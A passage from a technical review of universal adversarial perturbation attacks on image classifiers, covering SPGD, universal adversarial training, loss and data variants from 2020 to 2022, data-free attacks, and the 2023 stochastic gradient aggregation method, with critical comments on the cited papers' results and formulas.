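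SPGD's lead is even larger when training data is scarce. With 500 training images, the white-box average was 28.7% for the DeepFool loop and 63.0% for SPGD, whose results ranged from 23.4% on ResNet152 to 92.4% on AlexNet. GAP averaged slightly higher than SPGD, at 65.6%, mostly because it did better on GoogLeNet and ResNet152. Shafahi and colleagues also found that their attack on Inception-v3 improved sharply once the training images outnumbered the classes.

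### Training a network against the attack

The method was fast enough to make adversarial training a practical defence against universal perturbations. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has already perturbed. Mądry and colleagues did this with PGD, running a multi-step attack on every image at every training step. Doing the same with universal perturbations had looked impractical, because each training step seemed to require computing a new universal perturbation from scratch.

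Shafahi and colleagues avoided this by keeping a single perturbation and updating it alongside the weights. Their universal adversarial training aims at

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. For each batch, the algorithm first adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then takes one sign step on $\delta$ to raise it again. That step has the size of the whole budget, so a pixel that starts at zero can only ever be at $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$. Training takes about twice as long as usual. Training with seven-step PGD takes about four times as long as that.

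The update rule for $\delta$ mattered here too. With plain gradient steps, accuracy was indistinguishable before and after each update of $\delta$, so the network was training against a very weak attack. Sign steps produced a visible difference in accuracy and more robust networks.

The group then computed a new universal perturbation against each trained network, which is a harder test than reusing the one from training. Every column in the table below gives accuracy for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

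| Training method | Clean images | Universal perturbation | One-step per-input attack (FGSM) | 20-step per-input attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| With per-input FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| With per-input PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| With a universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |

Universal training gave the best protection against universal perturbations and reduced clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. It also gave some protection against PGD, although the training did not include PGD attacks.

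Universal training reduced clean accuracy more on ImageNet. An ordinary AlexNet had 56.4% accuracy on clean images and 3.9% under attack. After universal training, it had 49.5% on clean images and 42.0% under attack. A faster variant computes the gradients for the weights and for $\delta$ in the same backward pass, so it takes barely longer than ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 86.1% on CIFAR-10, but only 28.3% with AlexNet on ImageNet.

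This is a much better outcome than the 2017 attempt at retraining, where a new perturbation still fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of images. Mummadi and colleagues suspected that such early defences failed because the network overfitted to a fixed set of perturbations. They also questioned whether, in universal adversarial training, a perturbation that changes by one step per batch could keep up with the changing weights. The tests on finished networks are somewhat reassuring, because a perturbation computed from scratch didn't break them. But the attack in those tests was the group's own, and the DeepFool loop they also tried was weaker, leaving an accuracy of 93.3%. Universal attacks developed after 2018 may still break the defence.

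Mummadi and colleagues used a compromise between per-input and universal training. They split each batch into small groups, called heaps, and computed one shared perturbation per heap with PGD. This takes essentially the same amount of computation as ordinary PGD training. It made networks about three times as robust to universal perturbations on 200 classes of ImageNet, and about five times as robust on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Accuracy fell by no more than 5%.

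### Why per-input success rates are a different quantity

PGD on single images often succeeds nearly every time. SPGD uses the same sign steps and averages 92.8%. It is tempting to read the difference as a weakness of SPGD, but the two attacks solve different problems. In the notation of expected losses, where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images, they look for

$$\text{per-input:}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad\qquad \text{universal:}\quad \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x+\delta)\big].$$

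A per-input attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing each image, while a universal attacker must choose one perturbation in advance for all images. In the three-image example, a per-input attacker fools all three by using 0.9 for A and B and −0.2 for C, but no universal perturbation can fool more than two. A score of 67% is therefore the best possible for a universal attack in this example, but poor for a per-input attack.

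Mummadi and colleagues proved that the highest average loss an attacker can reach with one universal perturbation is never greater than the highest reachable with a separate perturbation for each input. They also covered the cases in between, using heaps, which are groups of images that share a perturbation. The highest reachable loss never rises as the heap size doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on, and the fully universal loss is no higher than the loss for the largest heap. Part of the gap between SPGD and per-input PGD therefore comes from sharing a perturbation, and the rest comes from SPGD failing to find the best shared one, but success rates alone aren't enough to separate the two.

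The tests also differ. Per-input PGD takes gradients on the image it attacks, so it has no generalisation gap. Its budget on ImageNet is usually smaller.

In the CIFAR-10 table above, the gap between the universal perturbation and PGD depends heavily on the network. The universal perturbation left the ordinary network with 9.2% accuracy, close to the 0% that PGD left. On the PGD-trained network, the universal perturbation lowered accuracy by barely one point, while PGD lowered it by more than forty. The success rate of a universal perturbation therefore doesn't predict how well a network would withstand PGD.

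The inequality applies to the best attack of each kind, so actual attacks can violate it. The ordinary network had 13.3% accuracy under FGSM but 9.2% under the universal perturbation, so one pattern used for all images lowered accuracy more than a single step computed for each image. The network trained with FGSM is a more extreme case. It was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, because it had learned to defeat that attack, but a universal perturbation cut its accuracy to 51.0%.

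### The same ascent in 2026

Researchers outside image classification still use this method, often as the standard universal attack. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to decoders, which recover messages from noisy signals in radio receivers. The sender turns a message of, say, 64 bits into a block of 128 values, each +1 or −1, and the redundancy lets the decoder correct errors. Recent decoders use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The universal attack adds the same vector to every received block.

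Their first attack, UAP-Grad, averages the gradients of all $N$ sampled signals and takes a step in that direction:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\delta\, g(Y_i,\delta)\Big).$$

The budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, so the update does not take the sign of the gradient. The function $g$ is the decoder's loss averaged over small random disturbances of the signal. This smoothing is necessary because decoders contain hard yes-or-no operations that would otherwise give unusable gradients.

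The second attack, UAP-PCA, uses an eigenvector computation instead of gradient ascent. It computes one gradient $q_i$ at each unperturbed received signal, then finds the unit vector $\delta$ that maximizes the average of $(\delta \cdot q_i)^2$. This vector is the leading eigenvector of the matrix $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i q_i^\top$, which standard software finds directly. The square comes from a bound on the loss. If the loss is smooth with constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the cap), moving a distance $a$ along $\delta$ raises it by at least $a\,\delta\cdot q_i - \beta a^2/2$, and the best choice of $a$ makes this bound $(\delta\cdot q_i)^2/(2\beta)$. The derivation isn't quite valid for a universal perturbation, because it chooses the size and even the sign of $a$ separately for each signal, while a universal perturbation has to use the same $a$ for all.

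UAP-PCA was nevertheless the stronger of the two universal attacks on both transformer decoders, for all four codes and all three noise levels. These are the results for one decoder, ECCT, on the code that turns 64 bits into 128 at the lowest noise level:

| Added to the received signal | Blocks with at least one wrong bit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,400 |
| A random vector | 1 in 610 |
| Universal, gradient ascent | 1 in 98 |
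| Universal, UAP-PCA | 1 in 58 |
| Per-input, one step | 1 in 28 |
| Per-input, PGD | 1 in 8 |

It is odd that an approximation beats ascent on the real objective, and cancellation is one likely reason. Increasing the value at a position tends to help the decoder when the sender transmitted +1 there and to hurt it when the sender transmitted −1. Over random messages these effects roughly cancel, so the average gradient starts close to zero, whereas the approximation uses squares, which can't cancel. The ascent had 50 batches and may also have stopped too early. Either way, a mean gradient can be a poor guide when the gradient's sign varies between inputs.

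The perturbation made for ECCT also raised the block error rate of CrossMPT, the other transformer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 920. The rate for sum-product, a traditional decoder, rose only from 1 in 680 to 1 in 600.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking of the attacks. The stated budget limits the perturbation to a thousandth of the signal's length, and even at the lowest noise level the channel noise is roughly 450 times as long as that limit. It is hard to see how a random vector so small could double the error rate, so the budget in the experiments may have been larger than stated. For another code, the error rates for the same universal attack differ by a factor of four between two of the paper's tables.

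The other example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, an agent that sees its surroundings as small images and keeps a running memory of them. One of their baselines, UAP-RL, is SPGD almost line for line: it averages gradients over a batch of recorded images, takes a sign step and projects. The loss measures how far the agent's choice of actions moves away from its normal choice. (As printed, the algorithm starts from zero, where the suggested loss has a gradient of exactly zero, so a working version presumably starts from a small random pattern.)

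Wang and colleagues credit UAP-RL to *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and colleagues, 2021), but the method they use under that name is different. The two main attacks in the 2021 paper add up DeepFool steps, as in 2017. A third attack, OSFW(U), is the closest to SPGD. It averages the gradients of the first few recorded states and takes a single sign step the size of the budget. Results for "the universal attack" in the two papers therefore come from different algorithms.

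With a budget of 24/255, UAP-RL cut the agent's reward by 23.3% in a simulated walking task, 14.3% in the video game Pong and 29.7% in Crafter, a survival game. In the walking task, PGD computed anew for every frame to lower the agent's own estimate of its future reward achieved only 12.6%. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the agent's memory, which averages out a perturbation that changes from frame to frame, whereas a fixed pattern keeps pushing in the same direction. To keep a consistent direction while still adapting to each frame, their own attack mixes 32 fixed patterns in proportions that change with the frame. It cut the reward by 26.1% in the walking task, 85.7% in Pong and 29.7% in Crafter.

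These results are consistent with the inequality. A per-frame attack at least as strong as the fixed pattern exists, but PGD doesn't find it, because PGD optimises each frame separately and the reward depends on the whole episode. The fixed pattern also isn't always stronger. MAD, a per-frame attack with the kind of loss that UAP-RL uses, reached only 1.8% on the walking task but 66.7% in Pong. Each figure is an average over five episodes, and in Crafter, where rewards come in whole achievements, several of the attacks differ by a single achievement.

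## 2020 to 2022: changing the loss and the training images

Three attacks from these years kept gradient ascent on small batches but changed the loss it maximizes or the images it uses. Later papers call them DF-UAP (2020), Cos-UAP (2021) and AT-UAP (2022). Their published white-box averages on the five standard networks are 92.9%, 94.2% and 94.9%. These differences are small, and each paper changed several things at once. Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to compute universal perturbations without any photographs.

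### The perturbation as the dominant feature

DF-UAP came out of an attempt to explain why universal perturbations work. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network responds to the image or the perturbation when the two are added together. They treated the network's logits, its scores for all 1,000 classes, as a description of what it detects in an input. They used the Pearson correlation coefficient to compare the logits for the perturbed image with those for the image alone and for the perturbation alone. This coefficient is 1 when one list of numbers is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

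The group first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs by adding the two photographs in each pair and giving the sum to VGG19. For 445 pairs, the network assigned the sum the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the label was that of the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's logits.

When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was added to an image, the logits of the image and those of the sum had a correlation of 0.91. When a universal perturbation computed to produce the answer "sea lion" was added instead, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the image. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that images behave like noise added to it. The logits of per-input perturbations, however,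 correlate only weakly with those of the sum, so these perturbations seem to work through their interaction with one particular image.

The main plots used a single photograph, and the effect was weaker for untargeted perturbations, which only have to change the label. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, has better evidence for the untargeted case. Its perturbation made VGG16 label 90.1% of validation images "brain coral". The classes that scored highest for the perturbation alone were nearly the same as those with the highest average scores for the perturbed images.

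Such dominant labels may occupy large regions of the image space, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested in 2017, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Random noise should often push images into large regions, yet noise that changed 42.7% of labels turned only about 50 of the 50,000 images into "brain coral". The dominant label also depends on the training images. When Zhang and colleagues used training images from one class at a time, photographs of quilts led to "candle" and photographs of accordions to "peacock".

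Zhang and colleagues could train targeted perturbations on other collections of photographs almost as well as on ImageNet, but Gaussian noise and plain white images gave worse results. The claim that images behave like noise is therefore too strong, since if it were literally true, noise should work as well as photographs for training. It seems that the perturbation has to overcome the structure of natural images, while their classes matter much less.

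### Two replacements for cross-entropy

For untargeted attacks, DF-UAP minimises the average over images of

$$\max\Big(f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne y} f_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. The difference is positive while the correct class leads and negative once another class overtakes it. When the rival leads by $\kappa$, the image stops contributing to the gradient.

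This does the job of the cap in Shafahi and colleagues' method, but the stopping point is tied directly to the change of label.

The new loss also treats confident predictions differently. The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.01 for an image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence and 0.5 for one at 50%, so the images furthest from being fooled have the least influence on the step. The gradient of the new loss, which is the difference between two logits, does not contain this factor.

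DF-UAP minimises its loss with Adam. In the targeted experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 batches of 32 images, or 32,000 image gradients. SPGD used 200,000 in the SGA group's test. The untargeted version of DF-UAP trained on ImageNet had an average fooling rate of 92.89%, the figure that later papers quote.

Cos-UAP needs no labels. It minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and the perturbed logits:

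$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|f(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

The value ranges from −1, when the two vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way, so it needs no cap. However, the loss doesn't include a test for whether the label has changed, so images that already fool the model can still affect the perturbation. Computing a perturbation took about a minute on one graphics processor. The update appears in the paper only as "Optim", with no optimiser named.

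Cos-UAP's average white-box fooling ratio is 94.20%, 1.3 points above DF-UAP's. Nearly half of the difference comes from VGG16, where the ratio rose from 94.3% to 97.4%. On ResNet152 the two methods are almost equal, at 90.1% and 90.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the perturbation dominant by maximising the similarity between the logits of the perturbation alone and those of the perturbed image. The average fooling ratio fell to 90.5%, with a drop of ten points on ResNet152. Combining this loss with the original one was also worse than the original alone. Dominance grew along with the fooling ratio during ordinary training, but it seems to be a by-product of a good attack and a poor training objective.

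### Training on harder images

These attacks tend to fail on the same images. Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations on VGG16, each of which left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images with their original labels. Any two of these sets shared at least 1,028 images, whereas random sets of the same sizes would share about 35. Many of the same images also resisted perturbations computed on other networks, and they tended to contain repetitive patterns and strong edges.

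AT-UAP makes its training images harder to fool. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), write the attack as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|x^*-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_2} L\big(f(x^*+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner minimisation moves each image a short distance to lower the loss, which makes the model more certain of the correct label. The outer maximisation searches for a perturbation that still fools the model. Near a flat decision boundary, if an image is moved a distance $r$ away from the boundary, the perturbation must push it $r$ further to cross. A perturbation that succeeds on the moved image therefore also fools the model on the original image, with some margin.

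In practice, the algorithm takes ten gradient steps with momentum on each image to solve the inner problem. As printed, these steps leave out $\delta$, so they find images that the model classifies more confidently when unperturbed, and these may not be the hardest for the current perturbation. The algorithm therefore only approximates the max-min problem. It also requires much more computation, since every image needs ten extra gradients before it contributes one to $\delta$.

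The main loss is simply $L=-f_y$, minus the logit of the label. The inner steps raise this logit and the perturbation lowers it, using Adam with 1,000 batches of 32. Li and colleagues add a second term to make the perturbed images in a batch produce similar logits:

$$L_c=\log\det(A^\top A),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the images' logit vectors, scaled to length 1. The term is zero when the vectors are perpendicular and falls towards minus infinity as they line up, so the attacker should minimise it. The printed formula adds it, with a weight of 0.05, to the loss that $\delta$ maximises. That would push the logits apart, so the sign in the formula must be wrong if the code does what the text describes.

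AT-UAP averaged 94.88% over five runs on each network, and 94.35% without the extra term. A control that replaced the inner steps with Gaussian noise of the same length got 93.14%. The paper doesn't specify whether this control included the extra term. Moving images in a chosen direction rather than a random one therefore helped by 1.2 points if it didn't, and 1.7 if it did.

The perturbations also became more dominant. Averaged over the five networks, the correlation between the logits of the perturbation and those of the perturbed images rose from 0.67 with clean training images to 0.78 with the full method.

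### Attacks without photographs

A data-free attack has the model's weights but no images from its training distribution. Under an ordinary classification loss, noise is a poor substitute for those images. In AT-UAP's data-free version, Gaussian noise around a grey image gave an average of 31.8%. Adjusting this noise until the model confidently assigned it a random label raised the average to 87.95% with the full method. The adjusted images look meaningless to people, but they contain patterns that the model associates with many classes.

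Another approach is to disrupt the network's hidden layers. If $A_i$ is the output of layer $i$ after negative values have been set to zero, and $z$ is noise, one such attack, GD-UAP, maximises

$$\sum_i \log\|A_i(z+\delta)\|_2.$$

The perturbation drives the layers to produce unusually large outputs, which interfere with the features that the network would otherwise extract from an image.

Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP* (2023), refined this by also using the negative values. Let $C_i^+$ and $C_i^-$ be the positive and negative parts of a convolutional layer's output. TRM-UAP maximises

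$$\sum_{i\le l'}\log\|C_i^+\|_2-\alpha\sum_{i\le l''}\log\|C_i^-\|_2.$$

Shrinking the negative values can push those near zero above zero, and the first term then makes them larger. The limits $l'$ and $l''$ exclude the later layers, on the reasoning that early layers detect patterns common to many networks. On ResNet152, the positive term excludes the last 70% of layers and the negative term excludes the last 80%. The inputs are noise and artificial jigsaw patterns that become more complex during training. The update rule as printed uses plain gradient steps, without taking the gradient's sign or using Adam.

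TRM-UAP averaged 86.4% in white-box tests. For comparison, Liu, Feng and colleagues reran GD-UAP in their own set-up. It scored 90.0% on VGG16, where older tables give 63.1%, and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, where they give 71.4%. The differences exceed 25 points and are in opposite directions, so the copied GD-UAP figures are a poor baseline.

PSP-UAP, the method in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, builds on the idea that a perturbation resembles an image. For example, a network might classify a whole perturbation as "safe" and parts of it as "brain coral" or "puck". The method therefore adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out ten random regions, enlarges them, and uses them as training images. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles them so that the perturbation depends less on details of the surrogate model.

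For each of these images $x_n$, the method measures how far the perturbation changes the network's output probabilities. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_n$, which is zero when nothing changes. The weight $w_n=1/D_n$ is meant to give more influence to images that the perturbation barely affects. The objective is

$$\sum_n\sum_i\log\Big(w_n\,\|A_i(T(x_n+\delta))\|_2\Big),$$

where $T$ is the random transformation. (With the weight inside the logarithm, as printed, a fixed $w_n$ only adds a constant and can't affect the gradient. Since weighting changed the results in the experiments, the code must handle it differently from the formula or let the gradient pass through $w_n$.)

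The table compares PSP-UAP with earlier data-free attacks and with two that use photographs. The transfer column averages the results on the four networks other than the surrogate, over all five surrogates.

| Attack | Training photographs | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | Yes | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| AT-UAP | Yes | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| PSP-UAP | No | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| AT-UAP, data-free | No | 88.0% | 59.3% |
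| TRM-UAP | No | 86.4% | 60.0% |

PSP-UAP is about six points behind SGA in the white-box test and more than six ahead in transfer. It beats SGA in 14 of the 20 pairings of different networks, although SGA transfers slightly better from GoogLeNet. PSP-UAP transforms its inputs and AT-UAP does not, so this doesn't show that artificial images are better than photographs. Transformations helped only when the inputs had some structure, and they made the attack worse when applied to plain noise.

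The term "data-free" also needs qualifying, because TRM-UAP uses a surrogate dataset to decide when to stop, and the PSP-UAP group chose its transformation settings with 1,000 ImageNet training images. Neither attack computes gradients on this data, but an attacker with no data would have to make these choices another way.

The transfer results depend heavily on the type of network. With gradients from DeiT3, a transformer for images, PSP-UAP fooled DeiT3 on only 9.5% of images. With gradients from ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, it fooled ConvNeXt-B on 86.6% of images but DeiT3 on only 13.9%. The paper attributes the low rates on DeiT3 to the method's design, which was made for convolutional networks.

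### Loss, data or optimiser

The fairest evidence comes from experiments in which one group changed a single component. The figures below are averages over the five standard networks.

| Component changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in targeted DF-UAP: target logit alone, then with the preferred clamp | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Loss in Cos-UAP: similarity to the perturbation, then dissimilarity to the clean image | 90.5% | 94.2% |
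| Images in Cos-UAP: one class, then all classes | 87.8% | 94.2% |
| Artificial images in data-free Cos-UAP: uniform noise, then varied jigsaws | 61.4% | 84.1% |

The loss matters, but the largest changes come from the training images, especially when real ones are unavailable. With only 64 photographs and heavy augmentation (random crops, flips and small rotations), Cos-UAP reached fooling rates of 96.0% on VGG16 and 91.8% on ResNet50, compared with 52% and 44% for SV-UAP with the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of small training sets to overfitting, which augmentation reduces, but the two methods also differ in loss and algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

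With plenty of photographs, there is much less room for improvement. SPGD, with capped cross-entropy and sign steps, averaged 92.8% when Liu, Zhong and colleagues ran it for their SGA paper. DF-UAP's published average is 92.9%, so its new loss and Adam together show no clear advantage over a well-run SPGD, although they may reach that level with less computation. In DF-UAP's own table, it leads the DeepFool loop by about ten points, probably more because of batch gradients than because of the new loss.

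Adam's effect is harder to isolate. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient, $m$, and of its square, $s$, and moves the pixel by about $\gamma m/\sqrt{s}$. The first step is essentially a sign step of size $\gamma$. After that, a pixel keeps moving by about $\gamma$ if its gradient keeps the same sign, and moves less if the sign keeps flipping between batches. The published $\gamma=0.005$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 1.3/255, close to SPGD's step of 1/255, so the two optimisers differ mainly on pixels whose gradient sign changes between batches.

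The two did almost equally well in Shafahi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 is a much easier problem than ImageNet, so the result may not carry over. AT-UAP's Gaussian control is more informative about the later gains. It keeps Adam and still falls short of the full method, so at least part of AT-UAP's improvement comes from the harder training images.

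## 2023: summing gradients before taking their sign

SPGD moves every pixel by the same amount at each step, whether the pixel's gradient is large or tiny. When a pixel's gradient changes sign from batch to batch, the steps partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues saw this as a main weakness of earlier universal attacks. They presented stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. SGA adds up the gradients of many small batches, then takes the sign of the sum.

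### How the signs cancel

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. Images differ, so the gradients of small batches point in different directions, and the sign operation then discards the size of each entry. They call the result "gradient vanishing". (The term usually refers to gradients that shrink towards zero on their way back through a deep network, which is a different problem.)

Their example uses four pixels and two successive batches:

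| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Total movement, signs taken first | 0 | 2α | 2α | 0 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Movement, gradients summed first | α | α | α | α |

Pixels 1 and 4 have the largest gradients, but SPGD returns both to their starting values. The step for a gradient of −0.01 cancels the step for one of 1.00 because both steps have size α.

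The effect on the loss is worse than it appears from the table. If the gradients stay constant over such short steps, a batch's loss changes by the sum over the pixels of gradient times movement. The first sign step raises the first batch's loss by 0.86α and lowers the second's by 0.69α. The second step raises the second batch's loss by 1.33α and lowers the first's by 0.56α. After both steps, the two losses have risen by 0.30α and 0.64α, whereas a single step on the summed gradients raises them by 0.84α and 1.31α.

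The two gradients in this example are perpendicular, so a plain gradient step on either batch would leave the other batch's loss unchanged. The batches conflict only when the attacker takes the signs of the gradients.

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. As evidence from real networks, they report the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which was low for small batches and higher for large ones.

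Sign steps were already known to cause trouble in network training. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give an example with one variable $x$ between −1 and 1, where the task is to minimise the average of four functions, $4x$, $-x$, $-x$ and $-x$. The average is $x/4$, which is lowest at −1. Picking one function at random gives a slope of 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Plain gradient steps drift towards −1. Sign steps go the wrong way three times out of four, so they drift towards 1, where the average is highest. Averaging four random draws before taking the sign gives the right direction 68% of the time, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that larger batches may restore convergence.

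Whether the sign steps are wrong here depends on the attacker's goal, though. Three of the four functions are lower at 1. Sign steps on single images work like votes, while a summed gradient follows the average loss, and a high fooling ratio depends on the number of images fooled. In the earlier example with one steep image and two gentle ones, voting would have found the better perturbation, and summing gradients restores the steep image's extra influence. The four-pixel example is a better case for summing, because a gradient entry of −0.01 means the pixel barely affects the loss, yet a vote gives it the same weight as a large entry.

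Karimireddy and colleagues propose another remedy, error feedback. After each sign step, the algorithm stores the difference between the full step and the step it took, then adds that difference to the next gradient, so nothing is permanently discarded. It also scales the signs by the average size of the full step's entries. For smooth loss functions, they prove that this method converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent. SGA has no comparable guarantee.

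### Why not use larger batches?

Averaging gradients over a larger batch makes them steadier and reduces the number of sign steps in each pass through the data. Both effects should reduce cancellation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SPGD's fooling ratio rose with batch size up to a point, then fell. They attribute the fall to sharp optima, an idea from research on network training.

An optimum is sharp if the loss changes quickly around it and flat if it changes slowly. The optimum is a minimum when training a model and a maximum when attacking one. A flat optimum is preferable because new data shift the loss surface slightly. Suppose one perturbation sits on a narrow peak with a training loss of 8.0, and another sits on a broad peak with a training loss of 7.8. Moving a distance $d$ from the peak lowers the loss by $50d^2$ on the narrow peak and $2d^2$ on the broad one. If new images shift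 both peaks by 0.2, the losses become 6.0 and 7.72, so the perturbation on the broad peak is clearly better on the new images, despite being slightly worse in training.

Liu and colleagues rely on Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), who trained six networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, using both batches of 256 examples and batches containing 10% of the training data. A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 reached over 99% training accuracy with both batch sizes, but its test accuracy was 80.0% with small batches and 77.3% with large ones. For a deeper network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones.

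Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the largest rise in the loss. On the small CIFAR-10 network, their measure was 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training. They suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one.

One of their experiments weakens the causal claim. When they trained the CIFAR networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, large batches reached about the same accuracy as small ones, but the large-batch minima were still sharp. On the deeper CIFAR-10 network, for instance, accuracy was 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch minimum had a sharpness of 469, compared with 8.7 for small-batch training without the altered images.

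Later research has made the link between sharpness and generalisation look even weaker. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. In their experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularisation, which usually helps a network generalise, often led to sharper minima. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even in smooth convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that flat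 minima may fail to generalise when training data are scarce.

One well-known objection to sharpness doesn't apply to perturbations. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the measured sharpness but not the outputs. A perturbation consists of pixel values with a fixed scale and a fixed budget, so it can't be rescaled this way. Researchers are still trying to repair the definition of sharpness, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on such rescaling. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a measure that already accounts for rescaling, so their negative results can't be dismissed on those grounds.

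There is also some direct evidence from pixel space. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, studied per-input attacks computed on several models at once. If $p_i$ is the nearest optimum for model $i$, a perturbed image $x$ falls short of that optimum by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i),$$

where $H_i$ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. The shortfall on a new model is small if its loss surface is flat or if its optimum is close to $x$. Chen and colleagues added a step that steers the attack towards flat regions, and it consistently improved transfer to models they had not used. The same formula would describe universal perturbations if $i$ stood for an image instead of a model, but their experiment doesn't test that case.

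A simpler explanation for why very large batches do badly in SPGD is that they allow too few steps. With 10,000 images and 20 passes, batches of 250 give 800 steps, batches of 5,000 give 40, and full batches give only 20. A pixel needs ten steps just to reach its limit, which leaves few for corrections. In network training, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued in *Train longer, generalize better* that longer training closes the large-batch gap. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports evidence that the gap comes from too few updates and disappears when the number of updates is adjusted. Liu and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because their larger batches also meant fewer sign steps.

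The batch sizes don't match either. SPGD usually uses a batch of 250, slightly smaller than the 256 that Keskar and colleagues call small. SPGD's batch is 2.5% of its training data, while their large batch is 10% and their small one is about 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

With 10,000 training images, the generalisation gap was small even for the DeepFool loop, which also leaves little for sharpness to explain. Sharpness could explain more when an attacker has few images or attacks a different model. The evidence from network training therefore makes it plausible that noise helps universal attacks, but it doesn't establish that SPGD with large batches ends on sharp peaks. Liu and colleagues inferred those peaks from falling fooling ratios.

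### The algorithm

SGA tries to combine the noise of small batches with the steadiness of large ones. As before, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\Pi$ the projection back to the budget and $\alpha$ the step size:

```
δ ← 0
repeat for 20 passes through the training images:
    for each large batch of 250 images:
        trial ← δ
        total ← 0
        repeat M times:
            draw a small batch at random from the large batch
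            g ← average gradient of the loss on the small batch, at trial
            trial ← Π(trial + α · sign(g))
            total ← total + g
        δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(total))
return δ
```

For each large batch, the algorithm copies the current perturbation and runs inner steps of SPGD on the copy, using small batches. Each inner step changes the copy, so the next gradient comes from a new point. The algorithm also keeps a running total of the gradients, with their sizes intact.

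After $M$ inner steps, the method discards the trial perturbation, returns to $\delta$, and takes one outer step of size $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of the summed gradients. It then moves on to the next large batch. If it kept the final trial perturbation instead, it would be SPGD with small batches and would have the same cancellation problem.

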